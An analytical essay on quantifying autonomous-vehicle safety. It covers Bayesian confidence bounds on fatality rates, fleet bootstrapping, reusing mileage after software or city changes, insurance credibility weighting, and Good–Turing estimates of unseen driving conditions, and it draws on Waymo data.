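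The result therefore depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. Raising the floor a thousandfold would cut the required distance to 2.2 billion miles. Without a floor, no distance would be enough, because the sceptic could say that a good fleet never kills anyone.

Zhao and colleagues compare the 3.88 billion miles with a "classical" figure of 243 million, the distance at which the RAND formula would show that such a fleet is better than human drivers. The 3.88 billion is for a stricter claim. An exact classical test of that claim takes 1.15 billion miles after one death, so the conservative method requires a little over three times as much driving, rather than sixteen times as much.

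One death raises the number of miles needed to support the original claim, that the car matches human drivers, from 69 million to about 1.56 billion, and two deaths raise it to about 3 billion. These figures assume the car stays the same, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* notes that a company would probably have to redesign or update the vehicle after a death, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

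No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal. The assessor said only that the rate is probably no higher than the goal, so the sceptic may put all of that probability, θ, exactly at the goal. Every rate the sceptic considers possible then violates the stricter claim, and the guaranteed confidence in it is zero. Claims slightly weaker than the goal can be supported, but they take many miles. With a θ of 90 percent, supporting a claimed rate less than about a third above the goal takes more miles than the RAND method would require.

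### Where the prior confidence could come from

A θ of 90 percent is high for a car that hasn't yet driven in public. Zhao and colleagues propose simple safety subsystems as one basis for it, and these are at least easier to check thoroughly than the machine-learning software that does the driving. The starting figure would be the share of similar past systems that, having passed similar checks, later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures could then raise it.

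*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of a crash over a period such as 1,000 hours. It uses recordings of human driving to estimate how often hazards arise, and tests of the car's perception to estimate how often the car misses them. In the model, a car moves between eight states, according to whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether something ahead requires it to brake. Each hazard lasts a random time. The car may detect it promptly, detect it late or miss it, and some missed hazards pass without a crash. This method needs far less driving than counting crashes would, but the model covers only hazards that call for braking, so it can't justify confidence about anything else.

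When the evidence doesn't produce a number by itself, an assessor can turn to expert judgment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe formal procedures in which experts say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. American nuclear risk assessments have used such procedures. The procedures make a judgment easier to inspect, but two careful experts may still give different numbers. Salako and Muhammad recommend then checking whether the difference changes the conclusion.

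Most of the final confidence usually comes from θ, the assessor's confidence before any driving. After 69 million clean miles, an assessor who started at 90 percent can be at least 95 percent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, so the miles added five percentage points. The guaranteed confidence is 68 percent for an assessor who started at 50 percent and 19 percent for one who started at 10 percent. This dependence on θ is the main objection to the method, and I think only better evidence for θ can answer it, though the method does at least make θ explicit.

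Evidence gathered before driving can include experience with earlier vehicles. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that even small design changes can alter a system's behaviour significantly, so the older results may not be representative.

Safety claims have also failed in industries with much longer records. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. They consider a system that its assessors are 99 percent sure will fail no more than once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in a thousand. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is then:

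0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. Proving a lower rate with the same 99 percent confidence would barely change the result. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Driverless cars have a short history of such claims to study, since few fleets have driven far enough to test what their developers believed.

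Waymo's record gives little support for 90 percent confidence that a fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers. Its rate of serious crashes is about one-twentieth of the human benchmark. A fleet 100 times safer would average 0.03 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more. But Waymo's cars were involved in two known fatal crashes over that distance. An assessor who excluded crashes that other drivers caused would have to exclude them from the human rate too.

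A company could choose a milder goal. If it starts with 90 percent confidence that its cars are 10 times safer than people, it would need 76 million clean miles to show that they are at least as safe as people, only 7 million more than with the 100-fold goal. With a goal of 5 times safer, it would need 86 million. However, a milder goal limits the strictest claim the company can ever support.

### Confidence bootstrapping

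Companies rarely wait for proof of safety before putting any cars on the road. They start with a few and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this confidence bootstrapping and works out how fast a fleet can safely grow. It asks how likely the fleet is to get through its next stretch of driving without a mishap, rather than whether the crash rate is below some limit.

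In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all, and the method again assumes the worst about the rest of the prior. The answer depends only on that probability and on how the planned driving compares with the driving already done. These are the starting probabilities needed for 95 percent confidence in no mishaps:

| Planned driving, as a multiple of past driving | Probability of no dangerous faults needed at the start |
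|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

An assessor with only moderate prior confidence can therefore approve a short extension, and the incident-free miles from it justify a longer one. For a very long extension, the assessor needs nearly all the required confidence from the start.

Suppose the assessor can approve five times as much driving as the fleet has already done. A fleet of constant size that has gone two months without a mishap may continue for another ten months. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of the time, and the approved period is only √6 − 1 (about 1.45) times the period already completed. Faster growth shortens it further. In one example, doubling production after five years reduces the approved period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

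Bishop and colleagues describe a test fleet that starts with one car driving 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the car's accident rate is close to or below the human rate for fatal accidents, and wants 90 percent confidence that further driving will be free of mishaps. This allows the fleet to drive a further three times the distance it has already covered. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those three months it has 13 car-months of experience, enough to keep the nine cars running for another 4.3 months.

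This limits how many people the trial is likely to harm, but it is a weak test of whether the cars are safer than human drivers. The last extension covers about 240,000 miles. Even a fleet that killed people at 40 times the rate of human drivers would have a 90 percent chance of completing it without a death.

Koopman rejects the approach for public roads. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the company relies on incident-free miles, a phased rollout or a claim that the system is "probably perfect". The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that safety testing without a driver is unsafe. Koopman would expand operation as the safety case grows stronger, rather than rely on miles alone.

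The mathematics supports part of this objection. Before the first mile there is no driving record, so the case for the first car's safety rests entirely on the prior. Bishop and colleagues themselves give examples of how wrong such a prior can be. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. But Koopman's alternative also depends on judgments made before the evidence is available. Bootstrapping at least limits the number of cars on the road while those judgments are least certain.

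Bishop and colleagues make weaker claims for the method on public roads than in places like mines and factories. A simple safety monitor in a mine might plausibly have no dangerous faults, but they don't expect that of a car in ordinary traffic. An assessor could assume a very low failure rate instead of zero, but the forecasts would then never improve beyond that rate, however well the fleet did. A single mishap also removes all confidence that the system is free of faults. They consider this reasonable early on, when a death would be a serious alarm, but any large fleet will eventually have a fatal accident even if it is acceptably safe. The method is therefore useful for a company's first cars but of little use for a fleet of Waymo's size.

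### Records that leave out the type of failure

A prior chosen to be cautious can still produce an overconfident answer if the record lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad showed this in August 2026 for a monitor that repeatedly decides during a drive whether to let the car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log may not show which failure occurred. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention to find out whether the braking was necessary.

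In one example, an assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in a slightly weaker claim. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records which of the two types of failure occurred. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs roughly 9 billion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence when the log doesn't record the type of failure, but about 10 trillion when it does.

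More information makes the requirement harder to meet because it gives the sceptic a new argument. If the log shows a missed danger, the sceptic can argue that a good monitor would fail almost entirely through needless braking, so the missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. In the 10-trillion case, the assessor has set a minimum probability for each type of failure, which limits how unlikely a missed danger can be. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types combined, the sceptic can claim that a good monitor never misses a danger, and after one missed danger no number of correct decisions restores confidence.

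The guarantee from the calculation without failure types holds only for the record and model used, even though the calculation looks cautious because it uses the least favourable prior. Salako and Muhammad report that Popov found a similar problem in 2026 when comparing assessments that did and didn't distinguish a vehicle's operating modes. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

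Their figures are counts of a monitor's decisions and don't convert into miles. But a fleet record that gives only a total number of crashes has a similar gap, because it doesn't separate crashes that are evidence of very different faults, such as one in which another car hits a stopped taxi from behind and one in which the taxi fails to see a pedestrian.

An estimate meant to be cautious can also be too optimistic if failures may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor state how likely it is that one failure makes another more or less probable. Salako and Muhammad applied a similar model to their monitor. As the failure-free record grew, the confidence they could guarantee rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a long run without failures can also come from a long stretch of easy conditions.

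## Whether old miles count after the software or the place changes

The standard calculations treat a fleet as one unchanging system on unchanging streets, but Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many software releases, at least two generations of hardware and five metropolitan areas. People usually cite the total to support a claim about the next release or the next city. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant updates or changes of environment.

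### How a pooled rate hides a change

Suppose a fleet drives 251 million miles with 0.65 injury crashes per million, close to Waymo's published rate. An update then doubles the rate to 1.3, and the fleet drives another 20 million miles, about five weeks at Waymo's pace in early 2026. The fleet has about 163 injury crashes before the update and 26 after it. The pooled rate rises only from 0.65 to 0.70, and the reduction compared with human drivers falls from 83 to 81 percent. That change is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in Waymo's figure.

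Looking at the last 20 million miles separately would reveal the problem. At the old rate, about 13 crashes would be expected, and the chance of 26 or more would be about 1 in 1,000. But splitting the record doesn't help with rarer events. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, so 20 million miles would average 0.2 serious crashes. Even if that rate rose tenfold, there would be an 11 percent chance of seeing none.

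Outsiders can roughly check whether safety has changed by subtracting one published total from the next. At both 170 million and 271 million miles, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Allowing for rounding, the reduction over the roughly 100 million miles in between was 80 to 84 percent. This is good evidence against a large and lasting decline in safety in the first half of 2026, but those miles still mix software from several months.

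The share of miles driven in each city also changes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, puts 40 percent of Waymo's miles through 2025 in Phoenix. Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix accounted for only about a quarter of the miles added in the same four cities by June. A pooled rate can therefore rise or fall because the mix of cities has changed, even if the fleet drives no differently in any of them.

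### Waymo's defence and Koopman's objection

Waymo defends pooling its miles mainly because splitting them reduces statistical power, making real differences harder to detect. It adds that recent miles outnumber old ones because the fleet has grown so fast. It also cites as precedent studies of automatic emergency braking, which often combine several manufacturers' systems. Those systems probably differ more from each other than successive Waymo releases do.

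The precedent supports a claim about the past. A study that pools ten braking systems can show that such systems have prevented crashes on average, but nobody would use it to approve an eleventh. Waymo accepts this distinction and tests every candidate configuration against acceptance criteria before release. It holds that good crash results after release build confidence in that process, and therefore confidence that new areas will see similar results. On this view, the old miles support the next release indirectly, as evidence that Waymo's checks have worked so far.

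Koopman objects that any update may void earlier experience. On the strictest reading, each weekly release would have only its own miles as evidence, about 4 million. Human drivers would average 15 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo 2.7, so one week would almost always be enough to show that a release as good as its predecessors still has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A week would not be enough to show that the release is as good as the one before. If an update doubled the injury rate, a week of driving would reveal the increase only 29 percent of the time, while 20 million miles would reveal it 89 percent of the time. A week of driving would also provide almost no evidence about deaths.

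Koopman's objection matters little for the claim that Waymo injures fewer people than human drivers do, but it matters a great deal for any claim about deaths. For deaths, an assessor has to count miles driven on older software releases or have no evidence.

### The two-version theorem

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much an assessor may rely on old miles after the software or the city changes. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown death rates, one for the old version or city and one for the new. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the old version meets its engineering goal ε, and for the new version states only the probability φ that it is no worse than the old one.

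Suppose the old version has driven a miles and the new one b miles, all without a death, and the claim is that the new version's death rate is no higher than p. The least favourable prior then has three points:

| What the sceptic supposes | Starting weight | Chance of the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are exactly at the goal | θ + φ − 1 | e^(−ε(a + b)) |
| Both are just worse than the claimed rate | 1 − θ | e^(−p(a + b)) |
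| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just worse than the claimed rate | 1 − φ | e^(−pb), almost exactly |

The guaranteed confidence in the claim is the product of the first weight and the chance beside it, divided by the sum of all three such products. It is zero whenever φ is no greater than 1 − θ.

The old miles appear in the second row but have almost no effect in the third. A long clean record makes it unlikely that the old version was dangerous, but only miles driven after the update can count against the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it dangerous.

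Take a θ of 90 percent, a goal 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim that the new version is at least as safe as they are. For 95 percent confidence, the formula requires these new miles without a death:

| Old miles without a death | New miles if φ = 100% | If φ = 99% | If φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
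| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million where the table has 177 million.)

After 69 million clean miles, the old version has just reached 95 percent confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor has a 1 percent doubt, it needs 19 million miles, and with a 20 percent doubt it needs more than twice as many miles as the old version drove.

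### When good news makes things worse

With a φ of 80 percent, the new version needs 177 million miles even with the old version's record, while the old version needed 69 million with no earlier record. An assessor might reasonably ask why the old record is useful. Zhao and colleagues reply that the two assessments start from different beliefs. The first starts with 90 percent confidence that the old version meets a very strict goal, while the second starts only with the belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old. An assessor who has separate grounds for thinking that the new version meets the goal should state them and use them.

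In the lower rows of the table, more clean miles on the old version can raise the requirement. With a φ of 80 percent, the requirement falls until the old version has about 360 million clean miles, then rises without limit. After 10 billion clean miles, the record is about three times as likely if the old version was nearly perfect as if it only met its goal. The sceptic has assumed that whenever the old version was nearly perfect, the new one is worse, so more clean miles on the old version become evidence that the update did harm.

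No fleet has driven close to 10 billion driverless miles, so the rise has little practical importance yet. The nearly flat part above it matters more, because going from no old miles to 360 million reduces the new miles needed by only 33 million.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found the same pattern under related assumptions, with confidence peaking at about 500 million failure-free uses of the old system. In one of their examples, confidence drops at the start because the sceptic gives some weight to the possibility that the old system always fails and the new one works, which the old system's first success rules out.

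### Better however good the old one was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace the paradox to what φ means. An assessor might know that systems built by a stricter method turn out no worse than systems built by a looser one 80 percent of the time. The assessor still doesn't know how often this holds when the looser method happened to produce an excellent system. Suppose instead that engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car, and change nothing else. If the monitor works as designed, the new car fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so it is no worse however good the old one was.

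They call the stronger assumption unconditional improvement. It requires the probability φ to hold at every possible failure rate of the old system, and it removes the paradox, so more good old miles always help. The help has a ceiling, however. With an unlimited clean record from the old version, the guaranteed confidence after b new miles is:

φ / (φ + (1 − φ) × e^(−(p − ε)b))

Before any new driving, this is φ. An assessor can learn from the old record that the old version was safe, but can't become any surer from it that the update did no harm. With the rates used above, a φ of 93 percent would still require about 33 million new miles for 95 percent confidence, compared with 69 million for an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence and no old record. With a φ of 95 percent or more, a long enough old record could in theory replace new testing entirely.

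The result then depends on φ, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest estimating from how often past changes did harm after engineers had verified them as safer. A company relying on this history alone would need 59 comparable updates, none of them harmful, to support a φ of 95 percent at 95 percent confidence. It would also need to confirm that none was harmful, and for severe crashes that takes more miles than most releases drive.

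The assumption also fits some updates much better than others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a company may change a car to improve its performance, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. The assumption is even harder to justify when the company retrains the network that recognises objects, because the new network may fail where the old one succeeded.

Engineers have long used the record of older equipment to assess its replacement, mostly for mechanical systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues describe the extra difficulties with software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Safety standards allow such "proven in use" arguments, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in a doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, that the standards don't specify how much weight the old evidence should get. Aghazadeh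 Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) find in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that the old evidence contributes most while experience after the change is still scarce.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much old evidence counts for an unchanged car that has driven through a city's winter and is now driving in its summer. They count scenarios instead of miles, and assume that 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones are adverse. From this they take a φ of 90 percent. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, also counting 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the guaranteed confidence from 84 to 90 percent. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one for every eight winter scenarios, and the benefit levels off with more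 winter scenarios.

None of these figures applies directly to Waymo. The two-version results cover records without a failure, but Waymo has been involved in at least two fatal crashes.

### Carrying the record to a new city

Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's published comparison covers five areas, because the company includes only places with enough miles to compare statistically.

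Those five areas give some evidence that a record from one city can apply to another. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have the most miles, together average 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Austin should have had about 14 injury crashes and Atlanta about 6. Waymo's figures imply 11 and 7. The agreement is loose, since Atlanta's 7 crashes are compatible with anything from half the average rate to more than twice it. Still, the older record predicted the newer cities' crash counts about as well as chance allows.

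The percentage reduction carries over less well because it depends heavily on the local human crash rate. Someone forecasting for Tampa should start from Waymo's crash rate and compare it with Tampa's human rate, instead of assuming 82 percent fewer injury crashes.

Insurers have to make such forecasts, because they must set a price before a new city has any record. Their usual tool is credibility weighting:

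estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average of all cities

Z is the city's credibility, which grows with its miles. The insurance-pricing paper applies this to 648 Waymo crashes of every severity that companies must report, from June 2025 to April 2026:

| City | Estimated miles | Own rate per million miles | Z | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
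| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

With these weights, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate. Austin's high rate therefore barely affects its estimate, which is sensible for a short record but would be dangerous if Austin really were a harder place to drive.

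Austin probably isn't as hard to drive in as the table suggests. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so the paper estimates each city's miles by dividing Waymo's total according to the city's share through 2025. But Austin's published total grew by about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, nearly doubling. The paper's estimate of 7.3 million miles for the whole ten months is therefore almost certainly too low, which makes its crash rate for Austin too high.

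The paper then tries giving more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. It divides seven cities into 5,239 small cells and trains a neural network to compare the cells by road layout, population, land use, commuting habits and human crash records. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. The forecast ranges for new cities are extremely wide. Miami's 95 percent interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250.

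Even the median forecasts look too low. For Miami, Boston and Denver, they are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities. The model multiplies its baseline of about 1 crash per million miles by roughly six for the software version involved in most of the crashes. The new-city forecasts seem to leave out that multiplier, which is a likely cause of the low medians.

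The more useful result comes from testing how well the model predicts each city from the other three. It does very badly when it assumes one common rate for all cities and much better when it allows cities to differ, but adding the similarity scores doesn't improve it further. Simulations suggest that even if similarity matters, it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage reliably. Waymo already serves more than twelve, so the obstacle now is the missing mileage for the newer ones.

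### Freeways and snow

Moving onto freeways is a bigger change than moving to a new city in the same climate. Waymo now drives on freeways and plans to report its crash rates there separately once it has driven enough miles. Its surface-street record is a poor guide to those results. About 63 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided were collisions at intersections or with pedestrians or cyclists, all of which are rare on freeways. Its smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, which also happen on freeways.

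Snow is a bigger change. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is preparing for snow with the same approach it used to validate those conditions. It began driverless testing in downtown Detroit in October 2026, according to Kast and Grainer's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026). Tesla is also bringing its robotaxis to the area, and WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) calls the winter conditions there potentially one of the industry's toughest tests.

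The two-version theorem helps little here, because it requires some confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The seasonal example carried evidence from winter to summer, and Waymo is going the other way. Even an assessor who saw a 50 percent chance that the new conditions are no worse, and had 271 million old miles without a death, would need about 297 million new miles, more than RAND's requirement for a fleet with no history. If the assessor put that chance at 10 percent or less, no number of miles would be enough.

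People also crash more in snow, so a fleet's crash rate could rise and still be lower than local drivers'. Checking that would require the human crash rate on snowy roads, but annual traffic estimates don't show how many miles people drive in snow.

### Data that would test the transfer

The most valuable missing number is mileage by software release. Federal crash reports already name the version involved, but only coarsely, and Waymo's reports over the ten months covered in the insurance paper list just three combinations of hardware and software. Waymo publishes its miles by location and not by version, so outsiders can count a release's crashes but can't calculate its crash rate. Mileage by road type and weather would let them calculate crash rates on freeways and in snow.

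A company could also publish a forecast before it opens a city. If Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles holds in Denver, it should have about 10 such crashes in its first 15 million miles there. If the rate doubles, it should have about 20. A count of 12 or fewer would rule out a doubling at 95 percent confidence, and Waymo would have a 79 percent chance of that result if its usual rate held. The test would take about nine months at the rate Waymo added miles in Austin in early 2026.

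The cleanest way to test a new release is to run it alongside the old one in the same city during the same weeks, assigning cars to each version at random. Traffic, weather and season would then affect both versions equally. A long series of such comparisons would also show how often an update makes the car worse, at least for the more common kinds of crash, and so provide evidence for the value of φ.

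## Estimating how often unseen conditions still arise

A fleet that moves to a snowy city will encounter situations missing from its log. Nobody can count those situations in advance, but a company can use the log to estimate how often its cars will encounter something new. The estimate depends mostly on how many types of conditions the fleet has encountered exactly once.

### The Good–Turing estimate

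Suppose a log contains n events, each sorted into a condition type. Take out one event at random and check whether its type appears anywhere else in the log. If it doesn't, the event was new compared with all the others. This happens only when the type appears exactly once, so if there are f₁ such types, the chance is f₁/n. The fleet's next event is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with n earlier events instead of n − 1. The total probability of all unseen types, the missing mass, is therefore about:

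missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces it to their codebreaking work in the Second World War.

The algebra confirms the shortcut. A type with probability p is still absent after n events with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up the second expression over all types and dividing by n gives:

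(expected f₁) / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 events. The derivation doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because one more event can only reduce the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an upper bound of 2/(n + 1) on this bias, which is negligible for a long log.

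A hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles and records 20,000 events. Sixty event types appear once and 20 appear twice. The missing mass is about 60/20,000, so about 0.3 percent of the next events should belong to types the fleet has never recorded. The fleet records 2,000 events per million miles, so its novelty rate is about 6 such events per million miles. If it then drove 4 million miles a week, as Waymo did in early 2026, it would record more than 20 new types in the first week.

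Chance affects this estimate too. With f₂ as the number of types seen twice, Skorski's formula for the typical error is approximately:

√[ (2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)) / n ]

For the imaginary fleet this is 0.05 percentage points, so the 95 percent range is roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent, or 4 to 8 new types per million miles. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best, to find more accurate estimators. These estimators had a mean squared error about 80 percent of Good–Turing's, so the typical error was about a tenth smaller. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty about how to define a type.

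### How many types are still missing

The same missing mass could come from a few types or from many. In the example, the 0.3 percent must be spread over many rare types. If it came from three types with a probability of 0.1 percent each, each of them should already have appeared about 20 times.

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the minimum number:

unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The fleet's counts give a minimum of 60²/40, or 90, absent types. The formula comes from assuming that N rare types are equally common and that each is expected to appear λ times in the log. Under the Poisson distribution, Ne^(−λ) of them should be absent, Nλe^(−λ) should appear once and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 should appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. The result is a minimum because more types are absent than the formula gives if some are rarer than others.

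If there are exactly 90 unseen types, each should occur about once in 30,000 events, or once every 15 million miles. But there could be far more, because a thousand extra types that each occur once in 100 billion miles would barely change the log.

The figure of 90 is also only an estimate of the minimum. The fleet could easily have met 12 or 28 types twice, instead of 20. Chao's formula would then have given 150 for 12 types or 64 for 28.

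Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes between how much one could discover and how much one will. Chao's formula addresses the first, but a company planning its next year of driving usually cares more about the second.

### Forecasting new types from butterfly counts

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce these counts of the rarer species:

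| Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. Their method alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

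118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a further period t times as long as the first, the general formula is:

new types = t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Here f₃ is the number of types seen three times, and so on. For a species that Corbet would trap λ times on average during the first trip, the probability that he missed it on that trip is e^(−λ), and the probability that he will trap it on the second is 1 − e^(−tλ). The product of these probabilities, with the second written as a series, is e^(−λ) × (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …). The chance of trapping the species exactly i times is e^(−λ)λ^i/i!, so summing each term over all species gives a count from the table multiplied by a power of t.

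With t at 0.5, the formula forecasts 45 new species in the first extra year, which leaves 30 for the second. For the imaginary fleet's next million miles, t is 0.1 and the forecast is 6 − 0.2, or 5.8 new types. The formula subtracts the 0.2 because a type counts as new only the first time it appears.

The estimate of 75 new species from Corbet's data has a standard error of at least 22, even if every capture was independent. The formula becomes useless beyond a doubling of the record. For four more years, t is 2, so the formula multiplies the count of species trapped 15 times by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. It then forecasts 8,388 new species. Without the six species trapped 15 times, it would forecast minus 188,220.

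Statisticians deal with this by giving the later terms less weight. Orlitsky and colleagues choose the weights by averaging over many random cutoff points in the series, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Their recommended weights give 104 or 121 new species for the four years, depending on how one rounds a parameter. They also prove that reliable forecasts can extend to a multiple of the original record proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible mix of species. Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about how the rarest types are distributed.

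### A limit that holds for any mix of types

The range of 0.2 to 0.4 percent assumes that the observed counts are close to their long-run averages. A cautious company might want a limit that holds however many types exist and however rare they are, and McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000 that there is one. As Lee and Böhme describe the result, the gap between the estimate and the true missing mass is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/√n. For 20,000 events, 1/√n is 0.7 percent, which is more than twice the estimate before multiplying by the constant.

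Skorski later calculated that the largest possible mean squared error is about 0.608/n. The typical error for the imaginary fleet is therefore at most 0.55 percentage points. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often large errors can occur, gives a margin of 2.5 points at 95 percent confidence.

| Upper figure for the imaginary fleet | Missing mass | New types per million miles |
|---|---|---|
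| Good–Turing estimate | 0.3% | 6 |
| With the approximate 95% margin | 0.4% | 8 |
| With the worst-case 95% margin | 2.8% | 55 |

The worst-case margin is so wide because it allows for mixes of types that are very implausible given the log. The error is largest when there are about 23,000 equally rare types. About 43 percent of the fleet's events would then belong to types seen only once, but the actual share is 0.3 percent. The approximate margin is more informative if the events are independent and the sorting is sound. Reducing the worst-case margin to 0.3 points would take about 1.35 million events. At 2,000 events per million miles, that is 676 million miles, about two and a half times Waymo's driverless total through June 2026.

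### What counts as a type

A fleet's novelty rate depends on how the company divides driving conditions into types. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses a common approach in which a type has two parts. The first is a scenario category such as "cut in", which covers every case of another vehicle moving into the car's lane just ahead of it. The second is a set of tags for details, such as a vehicle alongside that prevents the car from changing lane.

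They tested the approach on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They used ten categories. The rarest, merging into an occupied lane, occurred 819 times. They also used 18 tags, and every pairing of a category with a tag occurred at least 12 times.

No type appears only once under either scheme, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but new conditions could still arise on German motorways. If a type were defined as a category plus a full combination of tags, there would be about 2.6 million conceivable types, and some would almost certainly appear only once in the same recordings.

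De Gelder and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the data that fits the scheme. At least one of the ten categories applied about 75 percent of the time, and adding an eleventh, for cars with no vehicle ahead, would raise this to 100 percent. They point out that two labels, one for motorways and one for all other roads, would also give full coverage but could still miss important information. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether important details are missing, and leave measuring completeness to future research.

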